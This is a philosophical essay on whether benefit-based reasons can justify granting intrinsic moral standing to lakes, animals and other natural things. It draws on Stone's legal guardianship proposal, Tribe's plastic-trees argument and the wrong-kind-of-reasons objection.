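# Can instrumental reasons justify intrinsic moral standing?

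## The puzzle and the distinctions it depends on

A being has moral standing if others can owe it something. A person who breaks a window may wrong its owner but not the window, while a person who tortures a dog, on most present-day views, wrongs the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* calls this "moral status", which an entity has if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Standing is intrinsic when it does not depend on how useful the being is to others. Nearly everyone now credits adult human beings with intrinsic standing, but philosophers disagree about embryos, animals, trees, species and ecosystems.

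People who want to enfranchise an animal or a river (to admit it to the set of those whose claims count in morality, law or politics) often argue that doing so would benefit everyone else. A river protected by law can supply towns with drinking water. Children who learn to be gentle with animals may grow up to be gentler with people. These are instrumental reasons, which recommend an act as a means to some further end. Yet the advocates conclude that the animal or river matters regardless of what it does for anyone, and it is not obvious how instrumental reasons could support that conclusion.

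### Four claims

The difficulty comes out most clearly as four claims. Each is plausible, and they cannot all be true.

1. Intrinsic standing does not depend on usefulness.
2. Standing that people grant for the sake of its benefits depends on usefulness.
3. The only reasons available for granting standing are benefits.
4. People can justifiably grant intrinsic standing.

"Benefits" here means benefits to parties other than the candidate for moral standing. If we counted the dog's own comfort among the reasons for granting it standing, we would be assuming that the dog already counts morally, and the argument would be circular.

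Suppose that claims 1 to 3 hold and that people have justifiably granted an entity standing. Their reasons can only have been benefits, so its standing depends on its usefulness and is not intrinsic. It follows that nobody ever justifiably grants intrinsic standing, which contradicts claim 4. Any three of the claims rule out the fourth in the same way, so to resolve the puzzle one must deny a claim or distinguish two meanings in it.

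A sceptic rejects claim 4 and holds that people have good reason to behave as if rivers had standing, but no reason to believe that rivers have it. A familiar reply is to reject claim 3 on the grounds that a dog's capacity to suffer is a reason to count the dog, though it doesn't benefit anybody else. Another objection to claim 3 is that a thing is useful only to somebody or for something, so anyone who talks of benefits already assumes that something matters in its own right.

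Other proposals accept benefits as the reasons and revise claim 2. A person may adopt an attitude for its benefits and keep it after the benefits stop. A contract theorist may say that standing comes from an agreement that is generally beneficial and remains binding even when it is not. On a rule-based view, benefits justify a rule under which people stop weighing benefits case by case. This view also requires a distinction within claim 3, between the reasons for having a rule and the reasons for acting under it. Claim 1 needs a distinction too if usefulness can be the source of a value that a thing then has for its own sake. Most of these proposals face the objection that benefits are the wrong kind of reason, because the benefit of holding an attitude does not show that the attitude fits its object.

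### A lake and a mill

Suppose a lake gives a town clean water and fish worth 10 units a year. A mill offers 12 units a year for the right to pollute it.

If the town protects the lake for its use, it will accept the mill's 12 a year, spend 10 of it on water and fish from elsewhere, and be 2 a year better off. It would keep the lake clean if the mill offered less than 10.

A more complete account of the lake's value may raise that price. Suppose the mill wants a lease of only five years, but the lake would stay foul for twenty years after it. The town would receive 60 and lose 250, before discounting, so it should refuse. Or suppose the townspeople love the view and would pay 5 a year to keep it. The lake is then worth 15 a year to them, and again they should refuse. These are good reasons to keep the lake clean. But if the next generation cares less about the view and the 5 falls to 1, the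 total is 11 and the town should sell. The account includes only what the lake does for people, so the lake is protected only while those benefits are worth more than the mill's offer.

If the lake has standing, it has a claim of its own against the offer of 12, and a gain of 2 to the town does not settle the matter, though some offer might. Even for beings with the highest degree of moral status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the presumption against interfering with them may give way, perhaps when very many lives are at stake, but a moral residue remains, such as reason for strong regret. A lake's standing might be much weaker. Still, a town that fouled such a lake to survive a drought might act rightly and owe the lake a clean-up afterwards. If the lake were merely useful, the town would owe it nothing when selling it, though it might owe something to the fishermen.

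If standing were entered in the account as one more number, say another 5, nothing in a single day's sum would distinguish it from the townspeople's fondness for the view. The difference appears when circumstances change. Suppose the fish die out and the water turns brackish naturally, so that the 10 falls to 0. Or suppose an engineer offers a filtration plant and a fish farm that yield 11 a year at no extra cost. The usefulness test is whether an entity's standing would survive if it stopped being useful, as in the first case, or if something more useful could replace it, as in the second. Replacement is the worry behind the lawyer Laurence Tribe's essay on plastic trees. Protection for use fails both parts of the test, while a human being passes both. A clerk whom a machine outperforms may lose her job, but she keeps her claim not to be poisoned.

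Some philosophers build the test into their definitions. Green (1996), in *Two Distinctions in Environmental Goodness*, quotes Paul Taylor, who defended respect for all living things. Taylor defines a thing as having "inherent worth" if a world in which its good is realised is better than an otherwise similar world in which it is not, whether or not anyone values the thing or it is useful to any other being. Green doubts that much in nature meets this condition. She gives the example of the cane toad, which threatens many other species in Australia. Somewhere else it might be the only predator of a still more prolific beetle, and then its value would be huge. She thinks nobody can say whether it is good that a cane toad breeds successfully without first asking how the toad affects the species around it.

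### Kinds of value

Passing the usefulness test is necessary for intrinsic standing but not sufficient, and explaining why requires some distinctions about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* records an older usage that treats the value a thing has "in itself" and the value it has "for its own sake" as the same. Many people still call this "intrinsic value" and contrast it with usefulness. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that this usage conflates two distinctions. The first is between instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to something else, and final value, which it has as an end. The second is between intrinsic value, which comes from the thing's own internal properties, and extrinsic value, which comes from some other source.

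Her best-known example is a mink coat. In a passage Tucker quotes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, she says that people who want mink coats would not exchange them for plastic parkas, even if the parkas kept out the cold better. They want the coat as an end. But nobody would care about coats if humans did not feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economics and symbolism. So the coat seems to have final value that is not intrinsic. Tucker rejects the example. He argues that the coat's value derives from the value of other things, so it does not count as final on any current account of final value, and that the value people have noticed is sentimental.

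Green applies Korsgaard's distinctions to environmental ethics, where writers had come to call every non-instrumental value in nature "intrinsic". She thinks most of these values are extrinsic. For example, the Cape Barren goose was close to extinction in the 1970s, and preserving each breeding pair was extremely important. Some twenty years later the population had recovered, the geese were sometimes a nuisance, and one pair more or less mattered little, although the internal properties of a goose had not changed. She lists only two candidates for truly intrinsic value, the good will and the biosphere, and puts a question mark by each.

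She also points out that a thing can be a means to ends that are not human. In the lake example, suppose herons feed there and the town decides to count their good in its accounts at 4 a year. The total comes to 14, and the mill loses. The lake is still only a means, though now partly to the herons' ends, and if anything has gained standing, it is the herons.

In claim 1, "intrinsic" standing doesn't depend on an entity's usefulness, but it may depend on other facts outside the entity. For example, if the lake had a moral claim partly because it was the last clean lake in the valley, that claim would depend on an external fact but might still be independent of the lake's usefulness.

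In *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, Langton (2007) accepts the core of Korsgaard's proposal but corrects some details. Korsgaard had presented means and ends as two ways in which people value things, and Langton replies that there are more. A husband who treasures his wedding ring because of his marriage values it neither as a means nor as an end. Instrumental value also doesn't depend only on how people value a thing, since penicillin had it for thousands of years before anyone noticed. And a miser values money for its own sake although money has only instrumental value. This last example matters here because some routes from benefits to standing end with people treating an entity as an end, and the miser shows that people can be mistaken when they do so.

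### The painting and the drowning person

Something can have final value without having moral standing. Frances Kamm, a moral philosopher, distinguishes counting "in one's own right" from counting "for one's own sake", and Moosavi (2023), in *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, illustrates the distinction with three cases. A rock used as a murder weapon counts morally, but only as an instrument, because tampering with evidence affects other people. The *Mona Lisa* counts in its own right because its beauty gives people reason to preserve it, apart from any pleasure or enlightenment it brings them. A drowning person counts both in her own right and for her own sake, because she gets something out of being rescued, whereas the painting gets nothing out of being preserved.

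In an essay on embryo research in the Boston Review, Kamm compares a painting with a bird. The bird may be less valuable in its own right, but someone who spares it may be acting for its sake, since going on living may be good for it. Final value and moral standing therefore differ in kind, and no amount of final value gives a thing standing. This is easy to miss because philosophers define final value as value that a thing has "for its own sake", and use the same words for acting on a creature's behalf. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) proposes calling the creature on whose behalf people act an object of "ultimate concern". On its account, a memento has final value but is not an object of ultimate concern.

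The contrast also bears on what people owe, and to whom. *moral patients* (2008), which draws on Kamm, gives the example of Gwen, who promises Sam that she will water his plants while he is away. If she forgets and the plants die, she wrongs Sam, because she owes the duty to him even though it concerns the plants. Likewise, when a town protects a lake for its fishermen, its duty concerns the lake but is owed to the fishermen.

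DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, holds that nothing can have a sake unless it can feel, which rules out a lake. On his analysis, a being has moral status only if it has interests and other agents have obligations that respond to those interests. A car needs oil, and the moon needs to be left intact, but neither has a point of view from which things go well or badly, and he thinks the same of plants. Green, by contrast, attributes a good of its own to each organism, species and ecosystem. Korsgaard (2025), in *Natural History of the Good Selections*, now argues that everything good must be good for someone, so it is important to say who that someone is in the lake's case. The lake example shows only what would follow if the lake had standing. Readers who agree with DeGrazia can replace the lake with a herd of deer and keep the numbers.

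### Granting standing and having it

Claim 4 is about granting standing, while claim 1 is about the standing itself. A reason to grant standing is any consideration in favour of treating an entity as having it. The ground of standing is the fact that gives the entity standing. Many people would say that a dog's capacity to suffer is the ground of its standing. A government might have a different reason to grant the dog protection, such as winning the votes of dog owners.

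The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several instrumental arguments for granting beings moral status. Kant held that cruelty to animals may make people cruel to one another, so he recommended treating animals better than he thought their status required. Others suggest that if people did not treat every human being as having full moral status, they would draw the line in different places and end up mistreating some who do have it. The entry concludes that such reasons may be good, but that having them is not the same as the being having moral status, because people act on them for the sake of others.

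The gap between granting standing and having it is much narrower in law. A legislature can make a river a legal person by declaring it one, just as company law lets a firm own property and sue although nobody supposes that the firm can suffer. Legal standing can also outlast its original purpose. If lawmakers protect the lake for its fish and the fish disappear, the statute stays in force until somebody repeals it. Whether claim 2 is true of legal standing therefore depends on what "depends" means, since the lake is still protected after the lawmakers' reason for protecting it is gone. Moral standing does not obviously work this way. A council cannot make it possible to wrong a stone by voting for it. But theories that derive morality from agreements or rules imply that people create at least some moral standing, and much of the disagreement over the puzzle is about whether those theories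 are right on this point.

### Why benefits can look like the only reasons

Claim 3 may seem puzzling, since a dog's pain seems a good reason to count the dog. One source of the claim is a theory of practical reasoning, usually traced to David Hume, on which reasoning can find means to people's ends but cannot assess the ends themselves. On that theory, an argument for counting the lake has to start from something the hearer already wants and show that counting the lake would help to get it. The theory does not quite establish claim 3, because a person who already wants the dog to be comfortable has a means-end reason to protect it, and the benefit goes to the dog. To reach claim 3, one must add that the hearer's ends concern only the hearer, or only those who already count.

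Green worries about a similar theory based on biology. She writes that if moral values are merely the latest means of human survival to have evolved, then morality is a form of prudence, and it would be self-defeating if it required humans to curtail their own flourishing for other species.

Other people come to claim 3 through politics. They may believe that the lake matters in itself but still bring figures on fish and drinking water to the public hearing, because they expect nothing else to move the council. Green's discussion of how people settle disputes helps explain why. People are mostly content to let the market distribute comedy, because they think nobody is right or wrong about what is funny, but they want competent authorities to control poisons, because they think there is a fact about what is poisonous. If the councillors think a lake's worth is a matter of taste, like a joke's,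 they can only compare how much people want the lake with the mill's offer. An advocate who brings only figures may judge the audience well, but hasn't addressed whether the lake has standing. If the council protects the lake because those figures value it at 10 a year, it would have reason to give the lake up if the mill offered 12.

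## Stone and Tribe on giving nature rights for human reasons

Two American legal scholars thought that an argument from benefits could lead further than this. Christopher Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, and Laurence Tribe (1976; earlier version 1974), in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, wanted the law to recognise rights for natural objects. They defended the idea partly by its benefits to people, and hoped that people who adopted it would stop seeing nature as something that exists for their use. Stone worked out in detail how the law could put these rights into practice, while Tribe tried to explain how an appeal to human interests could change people in this way.

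### A guardian for the lake

When Stone wrote, the common law protected a stream only through people with rights in it, usually the landowners along its banks. He imagines a polluter who does $10,000 of damage a year to 100 landowners downstream. Each loses $100, which may be too little to justify a lawsuit. If some of them do sue, the court weighs their losses against the cost of stopping the pollution and ignores the fish and turtles. Any damages go to the landowners. A polluter who does $10,000 of harm to the stream, but only $3,000 to the landowners in court, may find it cheaper to pay them and keep polluting.

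Stone holds that a thing has legal rights only if it can bring legal actions, the court takes injury to it into account, and any relief the court orders benefits it. He compares two societies that allow slavery. In one, a master can sue a man who beats his slave and collect the fall in the slave's market value. In the other, the slave can sue for his own pain and suffering. Both societies discourage the beating, but the slave counts in law for himself only in the second. The stream's legal position was like that of the slave in the first society.

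Since a lake cannot instruct a lawyer, Stone proposes that it have a guardian. Courts already appoint guardians for people who cannot manage their own affairs, and trustees for bankrupt companies. A conservation group could ask a court to make it the guardian of a threatened lake. The group could then inspect the lake, monitor discharges, speak at hearings and sue in the lake's name, and the damages would go into a trust fund for the lake's upkeep. Stone argues that a guardian could judge what a lake needs, though critics might doubt this. He says that people can tell a lawn needs water when it turns yellow and loses its spring, and that government lawyers have much less to go on when they decide whether "the United States" wants to appeal against a judgment.

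Much of this should appeal to someone who cares only about people. A mill that pollutes a lake harms the owners of summer homes and motels, as well as people who sell bait or rent out rowboats. Their losses are usually too scattered or indirect to reach a court. A guardian could combine those losses into a single claim, also represent people not yet born, and make the mill face something closer to the full cost of its pollution. Stone expects his economist friends to have little objection to this.

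In the earlier example, the lake gave a town water and fish worth 10 units a year, and a mill offered 12 for the right to pollute it. A guardian might discover that the motels and the rowboat man would lose another 3. The lake is then worth 13, and the town should refuse. But the town should still accept an offer of 14. A guardian who counts only human losses therefore raises the price the mill must offer, without giving the lake any claim of its own.

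Unlike the economists, Stone would have the guardian also claim for dead eagles and inedible crabs, for the suffering of sea lions, and for the extinction of birds that nobody can sell. No market sets a price on these losses, but Stone answers that the law creates prices all the time. A book would earn its author very little if copyright law didn't make copiers pay. Lawmakers could make polluters pay for eagles in the same way, and courts could start from the cost of repairing the damage when setting the amount.

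He tests this on a nuclear power station that would save a million households $1 a year each but would warm the sea slightly and threaten a rare species of sea urchin. Preventing the warming would use up the whole million dollars. He does not insist that the urchins' habitat be protected, and he suggests, as one compromise, that the company establish a colony of urchins somewhere else.

A new colony may satisfy people who want the species to survive, but it does nothing for the urchins that the warm water kills. If individual urchins had standing, the company would have compensated the wrong animals. Stone can reply that the guardian's client is the ocean, which gets its urchins back, though he admits that it is hard to say where one natural object stops and another begins. He also acknowledges that when a court puts a figure on such losses, it decides what society will value rather than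 reporting what society already values. His proposal would therefore give legal standing to the urchins, or to the ocean on their account, without showing that either already had moral standing.

### "What is in it for 'us'?"

Stone admits that his proposal would lower people's standard of living as they now measure it, and he expects readers to ask what they would get in return. He finds the question odd, because answering it would mean justifying his view in the terms he wants people to give up. A man asked to share his legal privileges with women could ask the same question. Stone would also feel disingenuous giving the usual answers, such as the recreational benefits of wilderness, and he compares conservationists who do so with abolitionists who, he supposes, must have argued that emancipation would get more work out of Black people.

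Stone answers anyway, noting that eminent moralists have done the same. Socrates was not a hedonist, but he tries to refute Thrasymachus, who praises injustice, by arguing that immorality makes people miserable. Stone suggests that any argument meant to move people to act may ultimately appeal to their self-interest, however principled it sounds.

His first answer is survival. Pollution might warm the oceans, melt the ice caps and flood coastal cities. He believes people can avoid such disasters only by limiting their consumption and numbers, and that whether they will do so depends partly on a radical change in how they feel about their place in nature. He does not blame the damage on attitudes alone, since a belief in the unity of humanity and nature did not prevent ruthless deforestation in China. He thinks growing populations, wants and technology explain much of the damage, and that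 Western attitudes have mainly weakened people's determination to respond.

His second answer is that giving nature rights would make people better. He quotes Hegel, who held that a person has an absolute right to put his will into any thing and so make it his own. Stone asks why people need to extend their wills over things and keep them at a distance. Giving up some of that need would free people from illusions about how special they are and make them more capable of love. He thinks white people and men gained something similar when they acknowledged the rights of Black people and of women.

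In the first answer, people should respect the lake because their survival depends on it, so a cheap machine that cleaned air and water would remove the reason. In the second, the change of outlook is itself the benefit, so a machine could not replace it. People also cannot get this benefit while still regarding the lake as a useful object, because the benefit consists in no longer seeing it that way. But the beneficiaries are still human, and the answer gives people a reason to change without explaining what about a lake deserves the new attitude.

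Stone also describes a circle that anyone who wants this change must break. People resist giving a thing rights until they can see it and value it for itself, but they find it hard to value it for itself until it has rights. He proposes to start with the rights. He imagines two societies with the same legal rules, where judges in only one say that rivers have rights, and predicts that the two legal systems will grow apart. Where a rule is vague, as rules on who must prove what often are, judges who talk of a river's rights will tend to read it in the river's favour. The public will also start to talk of rivers' rights and pass more laws to protect rivers.

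This is a prediction about cause and effect, and later history does not settle it. *Standing for Rivers, Mountains—and Trees—in the Anthropocene* (2023) describes a widespread trend towards treating rivers and mountains as legal persons, with examples from New Zealand, Australia and Colombia. But the laws may have followed a change of outlook in those places rather than produced it. In the United States, Justice William Douglas wrote in a 1972 dissent that courts should treat valleys, rivers and lakes as legal persons. Yet according to *Where Nature's Rights Go Wrong* (2021), American environmental law has continued mostly to justify protection by its benefits to humans.

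### Plastic trees

Tribe begins with a 1972 decision by Los Angeles County officials to plant more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along the median strip of a boulevard, where construction had left only 11 to 18 inches of soil. The trees stood in epoxy-coated rock, and vandals tore some of them down. In 1973 Martin Krieger argued in the journal *Science* that people learn to want rare environments, and that public policy could teach them to want environments that are cheap to supply.

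Tribe sees no logical flaw in cost-benefit analysis and rejects critics' common complaint that it leaves out whatever has no price. An analyst who cannot price natural beauty can treat it as a constraint and calculate what it would cost to respect it. In the lake example, the analyst would report that keeping the water clean costs the town 2 a year, the difference between the mill's 12 and the lake's 10, and let the town decide whether the lake deserves that much. An analyst could treat the good of fish or of future generations the same way.

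Tribe thinks the trouble lies in analysts' and legislators' assumption that satisfying individual human wants is the only defensible measure of what is good, and that reasoning can serve those wants but not assess them. If, after suitable "education", people had no want that real trees satisfied better than plastic ones, then on this assumption nobody would have any reason to plant real trees, which cost more and die more easily. Many people would balk at that conclusion.

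In the same 1976 volume, the philosopher Charles Frankel's *The Rights of Nature* answers Tribe by asking why plastic trees would not be as good as real ones if they served human interests equally well. Frankel imagines a region where the real trees harbour insects that carry a deadly sleeping sickness, and the only effective poison also kills the trees and ruins the soil. Most people would then choose plastic trees, and he thinks they would be right. In normal circumstances they choose real ones, because plastic trees don't smell like trees, don't turn towards the sun and have no life of their own. He accuses Tribe of confusing a theory about values with the values themselves, since someone may hold that a thing is valuable only if it serves a human interest and still love forests.

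Tribe could accept the insect case, since he grants that nothing is wrong with plastic trees in some contexts. But the rest of Frankel's answer relies on people continuing to want the smell and the leaves, and Krieger's point was that policy could change what they want. The townspeople refused the mill's offer of 12 because their fondness for the view made the lake worth 15 to them. If the mill ran a campaign that taught them to care less about views, and the lake became worth only 11 to them, they would sell. They would lose 3 a year by their earlier values but gain 1 by their new ones. An analyst who takes wants as given can calculate both results but cannot say which wants the town ought to have.

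Tribe thinks that adding nature's own wants to the account would not help either. He borrows a joke from Mark Sagoff, who published a reply to the 1974 version of the essay. The Sierra Club had sued to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a California valley, and Sagoff asked why the valley wouldn't want to host a resort "after doing nothing for a billion years". The joke raises a problem for guardians like Stone's, since a lawyer who says a valley wants to stay wild seems to have no better evidence than one who says it wants the resort. Tribe answered Sagoff at length in 1975, but here he accepts the joke's point. He wants people to respect the valley because of what they owe it, and he doesn't think they need to attribute wants to it first.

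### How an obligation turns into a preference

Tribe draws his history of the assumption about wants from *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) by Max Horkheimer, a German philosopher of the Frankfurt School. Horkheimer held that the great systematic philosophers of the past had expected reason to discover which ends are worth pursuing, but that people had more recently come to use it only for finding means. Tribe connects this change with religion. In his account, Christians and Jews had placed God outside the world and given humanity dominion over it. When belief in God declined, people kept the dominion but no longer had anyone to answer to.

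Horkheimer predicted that a man who became convinced that the forms and colours of a landscape were merely subjective, with no relation to any meaningful order, would soon lose his pleasure in it. Frankel replies that Spinoza and Bertrand Russell denied that the universe has a moral design, and that this outlook is compatible with a love of natural things. He seems to be right, because people's enjoyment of nature does not usually depend on a theory of the universe. Tribe, however, needs only a narrower claim about what happens to people's sense of obligation when they defend it in public.

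He illustrates the claim with someone who feels obliged to protect a wilderness from strip mining. At first she sympathises with the animals and plants that the mine would destroy. She already treats some harms as more serious than others. She may think it wrong to kill the higher animals without a compelling reason, such as saving human life, and wrong to kill plants if people can reasonably avoid it. She may think some harms, such as radioactive contamination of the oceans, are wrong whatever people stand to gain.

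Then she answers an official survey or goes to court, where the accepted arguments concern people. She says that the mine will spoil the view, that other parks will become crowded and that future generations will never see the wildlife. Her obligation has now become a preference, and officials compare it with other people's preference for coal. They convert both into dollars to make the comparison look rational. She may have started out thinking that no amount of coal could justify destroying every wilderness, but Tribe expects the pressure to use a common unit to gradually remove that limit. He also expects that by arguing this way she will help make it the normal way to argue, which over the years may weaken the feeling that brought her to the hearing.

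John Stuart Mill considered a similar danger. He thought that people acquire their moral feelings by associating acts with pleasure and pain, and he trusted social pressure to keep those feelings strong even after people learned where they came from. Tribe allows that this may work for duties between people, because a community usually has an interest in its members treating one another well. But it often has no such interest in their sparing a forest, and social pressure may then discourage them from doing so.

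Tribe offers no data for any of this. Psychologists and economists have since tested a similar idea in experiments on whether payment weakens moral motives. Frankel thinks history suggests the opposite. Bentham, a utilitarian, thought it enough to remind people that animals suffer, and Frankel says that concern for animals and natural things has flourished most in the countries where science and utility were most popular. But he gives no figures, and his example does not quite address Tribe's claim, because Bentham appealed to the animal's suffering, while the woman at the hearing talks about crowded parks.

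### The spiral

If ways of arguing can weaken a sense of obligation, other practices might strengthen it. Tribe believes that most people have only vague ideas of what they want until they look for ways to get it and learn what those ways involve. He compares a planner who ignores this to a marksman who fires at a moving target without noticing that it is attached to his own arm. A county that fills its streets with plastic trees satisfies present tastes, but its children also grow up knowing nothing else. The argument that follows from this has five steps.

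1. The choices a society makes about nature shape what its members value, as well as serving what they value already.
2. If people treat nature only as a means to satisfying their wants, they will tend to become manipulators with little sense of obligation.
3. It is against their interests to become people of that kind.
4. If they treat natural things as holders of rights, their sense of obligation will tend to grow.
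5. So they have a reason, which appeals to human interests, to treat natural things as holders of rights, and by doing so they may come to respect those things for other reasons.

Tribe writes that giving nature a "fraternal rather than an exploited role" might well make us different persons, even though the argument for doing so ultimately appeals to human interests. He thinks this might well be true even when the resulting institutions decide, in particular cases, not to give up human opportunities for nature's sake.

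Tribe's first practical proposals are modest. Officials assessing a project's environmental impact could refer openly to obligations that people feel towards nature. Lawyers could sue on behalf of natural objects without claiming that anyone had interfered with human use. Society could set aside some large areas of real wilderness. He also supports guardians of the kind Stone suggested. He expects that most people would at first regard a forest's rights as a convenient legal fiction, like the separate existence of a company, but he thinks even the fiction would be worth having.

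But he hopes for more, because empathy can grow. Most people already find it natural that a dog has a right not to be tortured. Recognising dogs' rights may prepare them to recognise the rights of animals less like themselves, and perhaps one day of plants, which also need water and nutrients and also die. He doubts that the societies of his time could take seriously the idea that a mountain has moral claims.

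Tribe calls this movement a spiral. At each turn people revise their ideals in light of new experiences, and in time they also revise their procedures for making such changes. He describes the spiral as a middle way that avoids both manipulating nature for whatever ends people choose and declaring the existing order sacred, which might condemn everyone who is now poor or oppressed to stay so. People would revere what lies beyond their wants while still criticising and improving the world.

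He argues that they must also value the process partly for itself, because nobody can say in advance where the spiral leads, so nobody can choose it simply as the best route to a known destination. He adds that people could not expect a purely instrumental strategy to free them from instrumentalism. A man who respects trees only to acquire a respectful character is still manipulating himself.

To show that people already value processes apart from their results, Tribe observes that kicking a dog is different from tripping over it, and that lynching an innocent man is different from convicting him by mistake after a fair trial. These cases don't help him much. How people treat the dog and the man matters because both can be wronged, and applying that explanation to trees would assume that trees have standing. His third example, that music from a computer differs in important respects from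 a living orchestra's performance, works better because nobody is wronged when the computer plays. But the value here seems to lie in what the musicians do together. Similarly, treating a forest with respect might have value in itself even if people owe the forest nothing.

### Which human interests?

Tribe acknowledges that his first step says very little about how to decide actual cases, and that it relies, paradoxically but in his view unavoidably, on selfishness to defend the independent value of altruism. He replies that each stage of the spiral has inadequacies and that people move on by trying to overcome them. Later stages might remove the defect, but readers still have to decide whether to take the first step, and the only reasons he gives them for it are human interests.

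In a footnote, Tribe discusses the philosopher John Passmore, who insisted in 1974 that any ethic concerning the land and the life on it must be justified by reference to human interests. Tribe says the dispute with Passmore is merely verbal if "human interests" includes an interest in acting altruistically or fulfilling obligations, but real if the term covers only the satisfaction of personal preferences.

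The same distinction creates a problem for his own argument. If he means interests in the broad sense, he is telling the townspeople that they have an interest in fulfilling their obligations to the lake. They can agree only if they already believe they have such obligations, so the appeal to interests adds nothing. If he means interests in the narrow sense, his argument rests on preferences, which a clever enough planner can satisfy with plastic trees or change until plastic trees satisfy them.

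Frankel suggests a way between the two. Many human interests, he says, are not self-centred. People make sacrifices for their children, demand justice and hunt for the Holy Grail. An altruist differs from an egoist even if both do what satisfies them, because different things satisfy them. A townswoman may likewise want the lake to flourish for its own sake. A plastic lake would not satisfy her, and she can want this without first believing that she owes the lake anything. But her desire protects the lake only while it lasts. If she stops caring, or the mill's campaign persuades her, she has done nothing wrong on this account, and no one else has a reason to object on the lake's behalf.

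Tribe himself appeals to an interest in character. He warns that the logic of self-interest leads to "the loss of humanity itself". This is still the language of human advantage, which he has said erodes obligation, but his appeal differs from what the woman said at the hearing. The county can make up for a crowded park by opening another, but it cannot compensate people for having become manipulators, because they have lost the ability to care about anything except such compensation.

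Their interest in character, however, does not require protecting this particular lake. Suppose the town could form equally respectful citizens at less cost by having every child look after a rescued dog. Tribe's reason for protecting the lake would then lapse, just as the fishing argument lapses when somebody offers a fish farm. It therefore fails the usefulness test as a reason for granting standing, but the attitude it is meant to produce might pass. Someone who had come to respect the lake over twenty years as its guardian would not stop respecting it on hearing about the dogs. Tribe's argument thus casts doubt on the claim that standing granted for its benefits depends on usefulness, because people might grant it for the benefits and later continue to recognize it without them.

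Stone had called for a new myth, but Frankel doubts that anyone can produce a new faith or myth on demand because society needs one. Frankel says that people hold such beliefs only if they think there are independent grounds for them, and that they stop believing once they realise they believe because it is useful.

The guardian can partly answer Frankel's objection. She took on a job rather than adopting a belief on demand, and through that job she may have learned things about the lake that she now regards as grounds for respecting it. If they are good grounds, they justify her respect, and the benefits only explain how she came to notice them. If she has found no good grounds, the objection applies to her.

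Tribe makes a similar point about human rights. He argues that people need to understand their right to breathe or to see as theirs because the capacity is part of who they are, and that this need would not be met if an official assigned them the right because it was efficient. A lake cannot mind why it has rights, but people who granted it rights for the sake of their own characters might well find it hard to see those rights as more than good management.

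### Better by whose values?

Suppose the town values the lake at 10 a year, for water and fish, and the mill offers 12. The townspeople appoint a guardian for the reasons Tribe gives. A generation later, their children turn down the 12 because they think they owe it to the lake to keep it clean. The children are doing what they should by their own values, but they are forgoing 2 a year as measured by their parents' original wants, leaving character aside.

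The children's approval doesn't prove that the change was an improvement. The mill's campaign also left people content with what they had done, and "education" that reconciled people to plastic trees would do the same. If later approval were enough to prove improvement, Tribe could not object to either.

Tribe might instead rely on the values people hold before they change. He writes of the manipulators "we are in danger of becoming", and expects his readers to dislike the prospect. For those who do, the change is an improvement by their existing standards. But this gives no reason to begin to readers who would be happy to become manipulators, and those who already think people have obligations to nature hardly need the argument. It is mainly useful for people in between, who are uneasy about how they treat nature and cannot say why. Tribe believed there were many such people, and quotes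 Stone's remark that environmentalists want to say something "less egotistic and more emphatic" than their society is ready for.

Tribe also suggests two standards that do not depend on what either generation wants: change should always remain possible, and no single species should dominate for ever. The first does distinguish his proposal from the plastic boulevard. People who grow up among forests can still choose plastic, but people who have known only plastic will find it hard to choose forests, and impossible if the forests are gone. This is a good reason to keep forests, but it concerns people's future choices, and a few well-kept reserves might satisfy it. The second standard would give nature more protection, because it counts against human domination even where people keep every choice they could want. But whether it is wrong for people to dominate trees depends on whether people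 can wrong trees at all.

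## The objection that benefits are the wrong kind of reason

Stone and Tribe argued that people would be better off if they regarded natural things as having rights. A critic can accept this and still deny that the benefit gives anyone a reason to think a lake matters. Philosophers usually explain the objection with a story about a demon.

The story began with a 2000 book review in which Roger Crisp imagined that an evil demon would inflict severe pain on him unless he preferred a certain saucer of mud. The saucer would then be well worth preferring, but its existence would not be valuable in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, changed the story so that the demon demands admiration for himself. His threat gives people a strong reason to admire him, or at least to make themselves do so, but it does not make him admirable. Sharadin (2015), in *Reasons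 Wrong and Right*, gives an everyday version. Someone's generosity is a reason to admire them, and so is their offer to pay you for admiring them, but only the generosity bears on whether they deserve admiration.

These cases are a problem for the "fitting-attitude" analysis of value, on which a thing is valuable if it is a fitting object of a favourable attitude such as admiration or desire. On T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, a thing is valuable if it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it favourably. If every reason counted, the demon would be admirable. Defenders therefore need to separate reasons that bear on a thing's value from reasons of the "wrong kind". According to *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, the 2004 paper shaped the later debate, which also covers reasons for beliefs and intentions.

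The objection applies to moral standing whether or not the analysis is right. Suppose a foundation offers the town 3 units a year if its people sincerely regard the lake as something they can wrong. Together with the water and fish, this makes the clean lake worth 13 units a year, more than the mill's 12, so the townspeople have a good reason to adopt the attitude. But the foundation could make the same offer about the town's car park. If that offer wouldn't show that people can wrong a car park, the original offer doesn't show that they can wrong the lake.

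The benefit Tribe has in mind is an improvement in people's characters, and he might reply that respecting a car park would improve nobody's character. Perhaps people can sustain sincere respect only for things that merit it. If so, the improvement would be evidence that the lake merits respect. But the lake's standing would then rest on whatever makes it merit respect, and an advocate would do better to point to that directly.

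The objection also applies to Stone's suggestion that the new outlook is itself part of a better human life. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen consider the view that only mental states have final value. On that view, people may have reason to cherish a landscape for its own sake because the cherishing is valuable in itself, although the landscape is not. Although this reason is not instrumental, it is still the wrong kind of reason.

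### Telling the reasons apart

Derek Parfit's distinction between object-given and state-given reasons seems to fit these cases best. An object-given reason for a desire comes from facts about the thing desired, and a state-given reason comes from facts about having the desire. A dog's capacity to suffer is a fact about the dog, while the good effect that respecting dogs has on children seems to be a fact about the respect.

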